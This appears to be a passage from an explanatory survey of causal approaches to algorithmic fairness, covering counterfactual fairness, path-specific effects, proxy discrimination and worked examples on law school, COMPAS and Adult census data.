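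At Level 2, the modeler assumes an unobserved cause, such as knowledge or ability, that affects several of the observed features but does not depend on A. The modeler then uses the features and A to infer a probability distribution over its value for each person. At Level 3, the modeler assumes each feature is a definite function of its causes plus an error term, then calculates the error term exactly and uses it as an input. The test-score equation above is a Level 3 model. Level 3 extracts the most information from the features but requires the strongest assumptions.

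Kusner and colleagues' algorithm, FairLearning, takes the causal model as given and proceeds as follows:

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of U from the distribution P(U | X = x, A = a).
2. Replace the person's record with several copies, one for each draw.
3. Train an ordinary model to predict Y from U and the observed non-descendants of A.
4. For a new person, infer the distribution of U in the same way and average the model's predictions over it.

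The algorithm uses A and its descendants only to estimate U. They are essential for that estimate, so an organization that uses the algorithm generally needs to know each new applicant's race or sex to make the adjustment.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an alternative that keeps the descendants of A. The modeler computes an internal representation of the actual person and another of the counterfactual person, then gives the predictor their average. If A has two values and the counterfactual is exact, the average combines the same two representations whichever person is real, so the prediction cannot depend on A.

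### The red car

An insurance example from Kusner and colleagues shows why removing the protected attribute can make a predictor unfair. A company wants to predict drivers' accident risk. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars more than others do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents.

With invented numbers, let A = 1 for members of that group, who make up half of all drivers. X is a driver's preference for red cars, U is aggressiveness, and Y is accident risk measured from the average:

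X = 2A + U

Y = 3U

U averages zero in both groups, Var(U) = 1 and Var(A) = 0.25. The company can observe X and A but not U.

Suppose it leaves out race and fits a linear regression of Y on X alone. The slope is

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = 3 Var(U) / (4 Var(A) + Var(U)) = 3 / (1 + 1) = 1.5

so the prediction is 1.5X, minus a constant of 1.5 that is the same for everyone. Between two equally aggressive drivers from different groups, X differs by 2. The company therefore charges the driver with A = 1 three units more for the same driving.

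If it regresses Y on both X and A, the prediction becomes 3X − 6A. Substituting the equation for X gives

3(2A + U) − 6A = 3U

which depends only on aggressiveness.

| Driver | X | True risk | Prediction from X alone | Prediction from X and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, U = 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| A = 1, U = 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A = 0, U = 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A = 1, U = 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

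Leaving race (A) out of the regression makes its predictions unfair and less accurate, because a preference for red cars can come from either aggressiveness (U) or group membership. Without A, the regression cannot separate the two, so its slope is too low to reflect aggressiveness properly but still penalizes the group. With A, it can subtract the group's extra preference for red cars and recover U.

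But including A does not always work. Suppose red cars were themselves more dangerous, so that Y = 3U + X. A regression on X and A would then give 4X − 6A, which equals 4U + 2A. This is the driver's true risk, but it violates the criterion because the group with A = 1 pays 2 units more as a result of A's effect on car choice. To comply, the company would have to set prices by U alone and accept less accurate predictions. Kusner and colleagues show that the simple regression also fails when A affects Y directly. In the original example, fairness is compatible with full accuracy only because race has no effect on accidents.

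### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues demonstrated their method in 2017 on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States. The task was to predict a student's average grade in the first year of law school from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT), race and sex. Race and sex were the protected attributes. The researchers believed that these had affected all the grades and scores, so Level 1 was unavailable because there were no observed non-descendants to use.

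Their Level 2 model assumes that each student has an unobserved quantity called knowledge, which is independent of race and sex. GPA, LSAT score and first-year grades each depend on knowledge, race and sex. Their predictor, Fair K, uses the estimated distribution of each student's knowledge to predict first-year grades.

For Level 3, they predicted GPA and LSAT score from race and sex alone, then used the residuals (the differences between each student's actual and predicted values) as inputs to a predictor called Fair Add. In effect, Fair Add compares students with the average for their own race and sex.

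The researchers trained the predictors on 80 percent of the data and tested them on the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of a prediction's error.

| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

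Fair Add's error was about 5 percent higher than the full model's, and Fair K's was about 6 percent higher. These are errors in predicting actual first-year grades, which the researchers themselves suspected of bias. Predicting those grades less accurately may therefore not mean identifying the students who know the most less accurately.

To check the two ordinary predictors for unfairness, the researchers fitted the Level 2 model to the data and used it to simulate students with their actual race and sex, then with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both the full model and the unaware model, though the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex had only a weak effect on GPA and LSAT scores in the fitted Level 2 model.

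This check assumes that the Level 2 model is true. Under that assumption, Fair K is fair by construction, so the simulation cannot show whether it is fair to real students. Kusner and colleagues anticipated this criticism and replied that machine learning researchers usually test causal methods on simulations in which the assumptions hold, to see how the methods perform with limited data. That is a fair defense of the algorithm. The experiment shows that someone who accepts the Level 2 model should regard the unaware predictor as unfair, and it measures how much accuracy is lost by using Fair K instead.

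But the paper offers no evidence that the estimated quantity is knowledge. K captures whatever makes a student's grades and scores rise or fall together after accounting for race and sex. If family wealth raised these grades and scores among students of the same race and sex, wealthier students would appear to have more knowledge. The paper's supplement uses a more troubling label, "Criminality", for an unobserved factor in a model of 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. The model's only other input is race, which is assumed to be independent of this factor. The researchers presented the model as an illustration and did not claim that it had a solid theoretical basis.

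A later experiment shows how much a fairness verdict can depend on the assumed causal model. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, trained three classifiers on artificial data and measured how many negative predictions would become positive if A changed from 0 to 1. They used a search program to generate causal graphs for the data, under different restrictions on which arrows were allowed. When they forbade an arrow from A to one of the two features, the same classifiers appeared less unfair on average than when they required only that A come before both features.

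### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Few datasets have a causal model that researchers agree on. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) took its causal model for the law school data from earlier work, but had to estimate the models for its other datasets with an algorithm. Recent training methods try to reduce how much the user must know in advance, each by making different assumptions.

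In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) present a method that does not require a causal graph from the user. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on data from about 1.5 million artificial causal models. From each model, they generated a dataset in which a protected attribute could affect the other variables. They then removed every arrow out of the protected attribute and generated the outcomes again. The transformer learned to predict this second set of outcomes from the first dataset. For a new dataset, the user only has to specify which column is the protected attribute.

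The researchers tested FairPFN on 600 artificial datasets against several other methods, some of which had access to the true causal quantities. On 40 percent of the datasets, no other method did better on fairness or accuracy without doing worse on the other. They also tested it on the law school data and on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income. Changing A altered the average predicted probability by less than 0.01 on both, and accuracy was close to that of an unconstrained model. For individuals, the change stayed below 0.05 on the law school data and below 0.2 on Adult, and the second bound is loose for a criterion about individuals. The estimates of these changes again rely on causal graphs that the researchers assumed for the two datasets.

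FairPFN still depends on causal assumptions, because each artificial model it learned from has a single protected attribute with two values and no causes of its own. When Robertson and colleagues tested it on data in which the protected attribute did have causes, it behaved like an ordinary classifier. On the law school data, it removed the effect of race, but its predictions were more strongly correlated with sex than those of an ordinary model.

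Another approach keeps the causal graph and learns the equations. In *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, Kher and colleagues (2025) train one neural network to generate a person's features from A and U, and another to infer U from the features and A. Together, the networks produce counterfactual versions of each person. A penalty then discourages the predictor from treating these versions differently. It compares whole distributions of predictions. Earlier penalties often compared only the averages, which can be equal even when the spreads differ.

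Kher and colleagues report a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on artificial insurance data and a real dataset on crime. This evidence is thin because they ran both sides of the comparison with their own generator, which means it tests only the new penalty, and they judged fairness by the same measure that the penalty minimizes. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) goes further and uses a generative model to produce the counterfactuals, on the assumption that large language models already contain approximate causal knowledge.

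*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to correct the output of a predictor that an organization cannot retrain, perhaps because another company owns it. The method relies on the Level 2 assumption that an unobserved ability independent of A affects the features, and on the further assumption that the features and A determine this ability exactly. Its counterfactuals keep a person's ability but redraw other chance influences, such as a distracting neighbor during homework. Under these assumptions, a predictor is counterfactually fair if, among people of equal ability, its predictions have the same distribution in every group.

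The correction ranks each student's predicted grade among those of students in the same group with the same ability. It then finds the predictions at that rank for students of that ability in every group, averages them according to the groups' sizes, and gives the student the result. For example, if there are two equally large groups and the predictions at the 70th percentile are 3.0 and 3.4, students at that percentile in either group receive 3.2. Few students have exactly the same ability, so in practice the method puts students of similar ability into bins. Generali Lince and colleagues proved a bound on the remaining unfairness that shrinks roughly with the cube root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many people.

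They tested the method on Black and white students in the law school data. It removed about 99 percent of the original model's unfairness and raised the error by 5.4 percent. Fair K removed slightly more unfairness but raised the error by 8.6 percent, because it discards everything in the features except the estimate of ability. When they estimated ability with a neural network instead of Kusner and colleagues' model, their method removed 80 percent of the unfairness and Fair K removed 60 percent. These percentages are hard to compare with the earlier ones, because the measure of unfairness also depends on the estimate of ability.

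Chikahara's method handles cases where the causal graph is only partly known. Statistical tests on observed data can suggest which variables have a direct causal link, but often not the direction of the link. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of variables. Chikahara therefore groups the variables into clusters and estimates a graph of the clusters, leaving some directions undetermined. For each possible direction, the method identifies the variables that would need to be adjusted for. During training, it penalizes the predictor for the worst unfairness found across these possibilities.

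| Dataset | AUC, no constraint | AUC, Chikahara's method | Unfairness, no constraint | Unfairness, Chikahara's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| German credit | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.173 | 0.065 |
| OULAD (university students) | 0.697 | 0.660 | 0.061 | 0.001 |

AUC is the share of pairs, each with one case that has the outcome and one that does not, that a model ranks in the right order. The German credit result is the most encouraging, because measured unfairness fell by well over half with almost no loss of accuracy. On Adult, removing the protected attributes alone lowered unfairness to 0.018, and the further drop to 0.014 is smaller than the variation between runs.

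The method assumes that no unmeasured factor is a common cause of any two features. It replaces counterfactual fairness with the weaker test described earlier, which compares predictions across the whole population. A partial graph can be enough for that test.

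## The position that only some causal pathways are unfair

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of A on a prediction, including effects that run through something the decision-maker has good reason to consider. Suppose a moving company is hiring people to carry furniture. Sex affects physical strength, and strength affects how well someone does the job. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2021) uses a physically demanding job to show the drawbacks of banning every effect. Under such a ban, the company might have to reject a man in favor of a much weaker woman, and its predictions of who can do the work would get worse. The same company might also turn women down because they could have children. On this view, that would be discrimination, but hiring for strength would not.

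Several researchers have therefore proposed dividing the paths from A to the prediction into fair and unfair ones, and requiring only that A have no effect along the unfair paths. Which paths are fair depends on the decision. As Nabi and Shpitser (2018) point out in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, a fitness test is reasonable for construction workers but not for accountants, so the path from sex through the test to the hiring decision may be fair for the first job and unfair for the second. People disagree about which paths are fair, and users of these methods must decide for themselves.

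### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues classify variables rather than whole paths. A resolving variable is one that A affects in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory, such as department choice at Berkeley. A predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from A to Ŷ without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice (M) is resolving, the path A → M → Ŷ is acceptable, but a direct path A → Ŷ would be unresolved discrimination.

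If the analyst declares no variable resolving, the definition prohibits every directed path from A to the prediction. Kilbertus and colleagues call this a causal analog of demographic parity, although predictions may still differ between groups because of spurious associations. If the actual outcome Y is the only resolving variable, A may affect the prediction only through Y, which gives a causal analog of equalized odds.

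This approach uses a skeptical default, under which every path from A is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. Under a benevolent default, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. A proxy is a variable that A affects, that correlates closely with A, and that should not influence the decision, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. The choice of default matters most when the analyst overlooks a variable, which makes the predictor too strict under the skeptical default but may leave it discriminatory under the benevolent one.

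Proxies also avoid a difficulty with interventions on race or sex, because an experimenter can change the name on an application. Let Z be a proxy. A predictor exhibits no proxy discrimination if

P(Ŷ | do(Z = z)) = P(Ŷ | do(Z = z*))

for all values z and z*.

Other writers define proxy discrimination differently. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared earlier definitions. Some writers call any feature that correlates with race a proxy for race. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition of proxy discrimination also requires that the feature affect the prediction. Prince and Schwarcz add that the predictor must use the feature because of its link with race. A lender's model that used zip codes only because they predict flood damage could meet Kilbertus and colleagues' definition but not Prince and Schwarcz's. Tschantz concluded that the term covers a cluster of related concerns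 and has no single clear definition.

### Two worlds with the same data

Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no observational criterion can determine in general whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even after the analyst has chosen the resolving variables. They took two scenarios from Hardt, Price and Srebro's paper on equalized odds and found equations that make both produce identical data.

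In this example, A and Y each take the value −1 or 1, and A is equally likely to be either. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. "Normal around" a value means normally distributed with that mean and a variance of 1.

| Variable | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Normal around A + 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise around A − 1 | A + X₂ |
| X₂ | X₁ − A | Normal around Y |
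| Y | 1 with probability σ(2X₁), otherwise −1 | 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise −1 |

Suppose Y = 1 means that a borrower repays. In the first world, X₁ could be savings, which depend on A and determine repayment. In the second, A affects repayment directly. X₂ is a record that repayment leaves in a credit file, and X₁ is that record with A added.

The data match for two reasons. First, within each group, X₁ has the same distribution in both worlds. In the second world, X₁ equals A + Y plus random noise, and Y is 1 with probability σ(2A), which reproduces the mixture in the first world. Second, people with the same A and X₁ have the same chance of repayment in both worlds. In the first world, that chance is σ(2X₁) by construction. In the second, A adds 2A to the log odds of repayment and X₂ adds 2X₂, for a total of 2(A + X₂) = 2X₁, so the chance is again σ(2X₁). Since X₂ = X₁ − A in both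 worlds, each combination of values is as common in one world as in the other.

The best predictor of repayment is therefore a score equal to X₁ in both worlds. If X₁ is a resolving variable, the first world has no unresolved discrimination, because A affects the score only through X₁. In the second, the best predictor depends on A and X₂, so A affects it directly and along the path A → Y → X₂ → Ŷ. Neither path passes through X₁, so there is unresolved discrimination. Any observational criterion is therefore wrong about one of the two worlds.

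The verdict in the second world depends on drawing Ŷ as a function of A and X₂. Computing Ŷ from X₁ alone would give identical scores, and every path would then pass through the resolving variable. An analyst who declares a variable resolving therefore needs to know how its values were generated.

Data can sometimes settle the matter if we assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are never independent merely because of a numerical coincidence. The second world violates this assumption. Among people with the same X₁, repayment is independent of A only because the numbers in the equations happen to match. Kilbertus and colleagues do not consider such violations far-fetched, since designing a predictor to be fair can make influences cancel.

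### Canceling a proxy's influence

Their method for removing proxy discrimination uses a cancellation of this kind. Suppose A affects a proxy Z and a feature X, and Z also affects X:

Z = α_Z A + U_Z

X = α_X A + βZ + U_X

Ŷ = λ_Z Z + λ_X X

The analyst has to choose the weights λ_Z and λ_X.

1. Intervene on the proxy by replacing its equation with Z = z.
2. Substitute the equation for X into the predictor, which gives Ŷ = (λ_Z + λ_X β)z + λ_X(α_X A + U_X).
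3. Make the coefficient of z zero by setting λ_Z = −λ_X β.

The predictor becomes Ŷ = λ_X(X − βZ), and ordinary training can choose λ_X.

Suppose applicants take a written test, and speaking another language at home (Z = 1) lowers their scores by 5 points, so β = −5. The predictor then adds 5 points back to those applicants' scores. Deleting Z from the inputs would not be enough, because the test score would still reflect it. Any other effect of A on the score, such as the effect of worse schooling, remains in the prediction, as the benevolent default allows.

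The correction requires the causal effect of Z on X, which may differ from the gap in average scores. Suppose half the applicants have A = 1, and 80 percent of them speak another language at home, compared with 20 percent of the other applicants. If speaking another language at home lowers scores by 5 points and A = 1 lowers them by another 8 for other reasons, the average gap between the two language groups is 9.8 points. The extra 4.8 points arise because A = 1 is more common among applicants who speak another language at home. Adding back all 9.8 points would give these applicants an undeserved advantage of 4.8 points. If A is recorded and is the only common cause of Z and X, a regression of X on Z and A recovers the correct 5 points.

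Removing unresolved discrimination is harder. Replace Z with a resolving variable M in the equations above. The analyst now wants to remove the direct effect of A on X but keep the effects that pass through M. With access to A, the predictor can subtract the unwanted part:

Ŷ = λ_M M + λ_X(X − α_X A)

Without data on A, the method's only option is to discard X, which also blocks the acceptable path A → M → X → Ŷ. An organization that takes the skeptical default may therefore need to know each applicant's race or sex.

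### Discrimination as a path-specific effect

Kilbertus and colleagues thought that judging each causal path separately would be tedious in practice. Nabi and Shpitser nevertheless take this approach, defining discrimination as a path-specific effect of the protected attribute A on the outcome along the unfair paths.

They argue that a measure based on associations can miss discrimination entirely. In their invented example, an employer discriminates against people with prior convictions, and half the applicants are men. 99 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women have a recorded conviction.

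| Share hired | With a conviction | Without a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |
| All applicants | 5.95% | 5.15% |

A conviction reduces a man's chance of getting the job by 70 percent and a woman's by 80 percent, even though convictions seem to hardly matter in the overall rates. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5 percent of people with one and 12.5 percent of people without.

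To build a fair predictor, Nabi and Shpitser fit a statistical model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters θ that make the observed data most probable. They add a limit on the estimated unfair effect, g:

maximize L(data; θ) subject to ε₁ ≤ g ≤ ε₂

Here L is the likelihood, and ε₁ and ε₂ mark the range of unfair effects that the user will tolerate. The result approximates a "fair world", which is the distribution closest to the actual one among all those that keep the unfair effect within this range. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The same approach can describe affirmative action by setting a minimum effect along certain paths instead of a maximum, so that membership in a disadvantaged group counts for more.

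In a linear model where only the direct path is unfair, the constraint limits the coefficient on the protected attribute A. A limit of zero is the same as dropping A from the regression. With several unfair paths, the constraint limits a combination of coefficients from several equations.

New applicants pose a difficulty because they come from the actual world. An applicant's qualifications may reflect the very discrimination that the fitted model has removed, and nobody knows what they would have been in the fair world. Nabi and Shpitser therefore average over the possible values. With their simplest estimator of the direct effect, the prediction is

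Ŷ = Σ_m E*[Y | A, M = m, C] × P*(M = m | A, C)

where the asterisks mark the fitted fair world. The applicant's own M does not appear in this formula. Two women with the same covariates C get the same prediction even if only one of them is qualified. Nabi and Shpitser accept the loss of information as unavoidable, since using the information as effectively as possible is what they consider discriminatory.

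### The COMPAS and Adult experiments

Nabi and Shpitser tested the method on data about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Courts use its scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The news organization ProPublica had obtained scores for more than 11,000 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, along with records of who reoffended within two years. Nabi and Shpitser used the data on Black and white defendants and, for illustration, treated the path from race through prior convictions as fair and only the direct path from race to reoffending as unfair.

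In an unconstrained model, the natural direct effect was 1.3 on the odds-ratio scale, where 1 means no effect. White defendants' odds of reoffending would be 1.3 times as high if they had been Black with the same prior convictions. The constrained model had to keep this figure between 0.95 and 1.05.

| Model | Direct effect of race | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.3 | 67.8% |
| Constrained | 0.95 to 1.05 | 66.4% |
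| Race dropped from the outcome model | Not reported | 64.0% |

The constraint lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points for dropping race. These 2018 figures come from one dataset and depend on treating prior convictions as a fair mediator. If convictions reflect unequal policing, as in the earlier arrest example, the constraint does not remove that discrimination.

Nabi and Shpitser also tried to measure discrimination in COMPAS itself. They lacked the company's formula and some of its inputs, so they trained a model to predict a high or low COMPAS score from prior convictions, age and sex. They reported a direct effect of 2.1 and concluded that the company's model was, as far as they could tell, severely discriminatory. This is weak evidence, because a score calculated only from convictions, age and sex cannot depend directly on race, so its own natural direct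 effect is zero. The 2.1 comes from a wider model that includes race and has to match the approximated score only after averaging over race.

Their second experiment used the Adult census dataset to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They counted the direct effect of sex as unfair, along with every path that starts by affecting marital status. They treated paths through education or occupation as fair unless those paths also ran through marital status. The unfair effect was an odds ratio of 3.16, meaning that a woman's odds of a high income would have been more than three times as high if her sex and marital status had been as they would be for a man. Limiting this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82 to 72 percent. Dropping sex from the inputs left accuracy at 82 percent but did not remove the unfair effect.

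Predicting a low income for everyone would be more accurate than 72 percent, because about three-quarters of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less.

### Correcting only what traveled along an unfair path

Chiappa (2019) attributed most of that loss to the averaging. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* proposes keeping each person's own features and correcting only for the influence of the protected attribute A along unfair paths. A decision is fair to an individual if it matches the one they would have received had A taken a different value along the unfair paths only.

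In the moving company example, let M₁ be years of physical work, M₂ the score on a strength test, and Y a supervisor's rating of job performance. All the numbers are invented.

M₁ = 6 − 2A + U₁

M₂ = 50 − 10A + 3M₁ + U₂

Y = 2M₁ + M₂ − 5A

Women (A = 1) have two fewer years of experience because earlier employers turned them away, and supervisors rate them 5 points too low. The company regards both effects as unfair, but it accepts the direct effect of sex on strength, which accounts for 10 points on the test. Experience also builds strength, so the test score reflects the unfair gap in experience as well as the direct effect the company accepts.

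One woman has 5 years of experience and a test score of 58. Chiappa's method uses the steps for computing a counterfactual, but changes A only where its influence is unfair:

1. Infer her background factors: U₁ = 5 − 4 = 1, and U₂ = 58 − (50 − 10 + 15) = 3.
2. Correct her experience by removing the unfair effect: M₁ = 6 + 1 = 7.
3. Recompute her test score with the corrected experience but keep the fair effect of sex: M₂ = 50 − 10 + 21 + 3 = 64.
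4. Predict her rating without the supervisors' penalty: Ŷ = 14 + 64 = 78.

Other approaches give her different ratings.

| Approach | Predicted rating |
|---|---|
| No correction | 63 |
| Remove only the supervisors' penalty | 68 |
| Nabi and Shpitser's averaging | 70 |
| Chiappa's correction | 78 |
| Remove every effect of sex | 88 |

The third row assumes that the constrained fit sets the two unfair coefficients to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Every woman then scores 70, however strong or experienced she is. Chiappa's correction gives this woman 8 points more because her background factors are better than average.

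Chiappa also compared the method with a cancellation like the one Kilbertus and colleagues use. In this example, the cancellation would base the prediction on M₂ − 3M₁, which would remove all the information in M₁, including differences in experience unrelated to sex.

Kusner and colleagues' path-dependent definition is stricter than Chiappa's here. It keeps features at their observed values if they lie on no unfair path, and requires the prediction's distribution to stay the same when A changes and the other features respond. At Berkeley, department choice stays fixed, so the definition tests only the direct path. In the moving example, the strength test lies on an unfair path through experience, so it must respond to the whole change in A, including the direct effect that the company considers fair. A prediction of 88 for this woman would satisfy the definition, but Chiappa's 78 would not.

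*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that, when no unmeasured factor affects more than one of the variables, the Berkeley data are compatible with the definition exactly when admission is independent of sex within each department. The data can pass this test even if the committees took sex into account, because admission rates alone do not determine how an applicant would have fared as a member of the other sex, as the two admission rules for department A showed earlier.

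To handle nonlinear equations, Chiappa used neural networks with an unobserved variable for each feature that needs correcting. If the assumed equations are wrong, the inferred background factors can still depend on A, and the correction will leave some of the unfair effect. Chiappa therefore added a penalty that pushes the inferred factors toward the same distribution for men and women.

On the Adult dataset, an uncorrected model was 82.7 percent accurate. Chiappa's method reached 81.2 percent with no penalty and 73.4 percent with the largest one. Chiappa considered the model fair at about 78 percent accuracy, because at that penalty the inferred factors looked similar for men and women. Nabi and Shpitser's method reached 73.8 percent with a limit too loose to have any effect and 73.4 percent with a strict one. The constraint itself therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and averaging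 accounted for nearly all the rest of the drop.

The advantage of Chiappa's method is less certain. It depends on judging from histograms when the two distributions are similar enough. With the largest penalty, the method was no more accurate than Nabi and Shpitser's. On a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, accuracy stayed at 76.0 percent whatever the penalty.

### Average effects and individuals

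Nabi and Shpitser's constraint concerns an average, and Chikahara and colleagues object that large gains and losses can cancel out in it, as in the population-wide test described earlier. Chiappa's definition protects individuals, but Chikahara and colleagues object that her approach guarantees this only if the data come from equations in which background factors are added to the effects of the other variables.

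Their alternative is to limit the probability that a person's decision would change if A changed along the unfair paths. No dataset contains both decisions for the same person, so this probability is unknown. But it can't exceed a limit that depends only on the share of people accepted in each case. Let q₀ be the share accepted with A = 0 on every path, and q₁ the share accepted with A = 1 on the unfair paths and A = 0 on the others. Then

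P(decision changes) ≤ 2[q₁(1 − q₀) + q₀(1 − q₁)]

Training penalizes the classifier according to the right-hand side. Chikahara and colleagues report much fairer predictions for individuals at a slight cost in accuracy.

However, the guarantee is weak for ordinary decisions. If a classifier accepts half the population in both cases, the right-hand side equals 1, so the bound rules out nothing. The right-hand side approaches zero only when the classifier accepts nearly everyone or nearly no one. Chikahara and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be too severe.

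### Preserving accuracy and legitimate influence

The 2018 method requires a constrained optimization that is difficult to solve, and its averaging discards information. In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) address both problems. They rewrite the model so that the unfair effect is a single coefficient, which ordinary software can set to zero. They also train on past and new applicants together and allow the distribution of the covariates C to change under the constraint, so that the prediction can use all of a new applicant's features. The model must be retrained whenever new applicants arrive.

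They tested these changes on artificial data with a direct effect of 2.19.

| Method | Direct effect | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.19 | 0.999 |
| 2018 method | 0.05 | 3.497 |
| Single coefficient | 0.00 | 3.377 |
| Adjusted covariate distribution | 0.02 | 1.166 |
| Both changes | 0.00 | 1.569 |

Almost all the improvement came from no longer averaging out the applicants' features. Nabi and colleagues add that their approach needs no assumptions about unobserved variables beyond those in the causal graph, whereas Chiappa's needs assumptions that are often hard to verify.

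Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, worked out the most accurate predictor that has no unfair effect on average. For squared error, it is

Ŷ*(x, a) = Ŷ(x, a) − δ × D(x, a) / Var(D)

where Ŷ is the best unconstrained predictor and δ is its unfair effect. D measures how strongly a change in the prediction for people with features x and attribute a would alter that effect. The formula makes the largest changes where they do the most to remove unfairness. The average squared change in the predictions is δ²/Var(D), which puts an exact price on the constraint.

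Suppose 10 percent of people belong to a minority, their predictions are 10 points too low because of an unfair effect, and there are no other features. Treating everyone as a member of the majority would raise the minority's predictions by 10 points. The formula instead raises them by 9 and lowers the majority's by 1, so the average squared change is 9 instead of 10 and the population's average prediction stays the same. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded outcomes, so the formula is optimal only if the goal is still to match those outcomes as closely as fairness allows.

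These methods remove unfair effects, but most do not require that the fair effects keep their proper size. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) adds this requirement and extends the approach to continuous attributes such as age, for which comparing every pair of values would be impractical. It uses derivatives, which measure how much one variable responds to a small change in another. The product of the derivatives along an unfair path must be zero. Along a fair path, each variable's average response to the one before it must be the same in the predictor as in the process that generated the data.

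The earlier pay example, in which a year of experience is worth $2,000, women have two fewer years and the direct penalty for being a woman is $3,000, shows why the second condition matters. If the path through experience is acceptable, a fair predictor would add $2,000 for each year of experience and ignore sex. Suppose the firm instead drops sex from the data and fits a regression of pay on experience alone. If half the applicants are women and experience has a variance of 1 within each sex, the regression adds $2,750 for each year. This figure is too high because women have less experience, so part of the penalty for being a woman is counted as an effect of inexperience. The predicted gap between the average man and the average woman is $5,500, although the difference in experience justifies only $4,000. This predictor meets the first condition, because it has no direct path from sex,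 but it fails the second.

Edström and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for the existence of a predictor that meets both requirements. When one exists, their algorithm constructs it. Otherwise, the user chooses how to balance removing unfair effects against preserving fair ones. They apply the method to COMPAS, treating age and race as protected attributes and the number of prior offenses as a legitimate influence.

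## The position that the whole disparity should be divided into direct, indirect and spurious parts

The methods described so far limit how the protected attribute A may affect a prediction. A court or regulator usually starts from a gap between two groups' average outcomes and wants to explain all of it. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, argued that direct and indirect effects alone are not enough to explain the whole gap, because part of it may not be an effect of A.

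### Gaps without effects, and effects without gaps

One example for this position is a lawsuit over religious discrimination in hiring. A company hires only people with higher education. In this imagined society, educated people are less likely to be religious, and believers tend to live near their places of worship. The company ignores religion and address, yet it hires nonbelievers far more often than believers. The court asks an expert witness to look for discrimination.

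Here A is religious belief, C is education and M is where the applicant lives. The expert calculates the total effect and the natural direct and indirect effects, and finds no effect. In Zhang and Bareinboim's simulation of 5,000 cases, the natural direct effect was 0.015 and the natural indirect effect 0.02, both sampling noise. Yet every nonbeliever was hired and every believer rejected, which is the widest possible gap.

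The expert's calculations are correct, since changing an applicant's religion would not have changed any decision. The gap exists because education affects both religion and hiring. Natural effects divide only the total effect of A, so they leave out any association that A does not cause. Adjusting for education removes this association from the estimates without measuring it.

Large direct and indirect effects can also exist when the overall disparity is small. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the two effects were each about 80 percentage points in size, but the observed disparity was less than one point.

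Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, which became a book-length monograph in 2024, use a similar cancellation to criticize counterfactual fairness. Suppose the women at a startup perform better than the men, but an executive's unconscious bias lowers their pay:

M = A + U_M

Y = −A + M + U_Y

Here A = 1 for women, M is performance and Y is pay. Being a woman raises performance by one unit, which adds one unit to pay, but the executive's bias takes one unit of pay away. Every woman therefore earns what she would have earned as a man, so her pay is counterfactually fair. But she earns less than a man who performs equally well. Kusner and colleagues' path-dependent variant would detect this if the analyst had already decided to test the direct path separately.

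### Effects for the members of one group

Natural effects are averages over the whole population, while an observed disparity compares two groups whose members may differ in many ways. To connect them, Zhang and Bareinboim define effects for the members of one group. For a change from A = 0 to A = 1, the counterfactual direct and indirect effects in the group with A = a are:

DE(0 → 1 | a) = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0) | A = a]

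IE(0 → 1 | a) = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0) | A = a]

These are Pearl's natural effects with the average restricted to one group. The counterfactual spurious effect has a different form:

SE(0 → 1) = E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]

The spurious part is the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone had A = 0, so it cannot be an effect of A. In the hiring lawsuit, it accounts for the entire gap, because the believers would still have lacked the education that the company required if they had not been religious.

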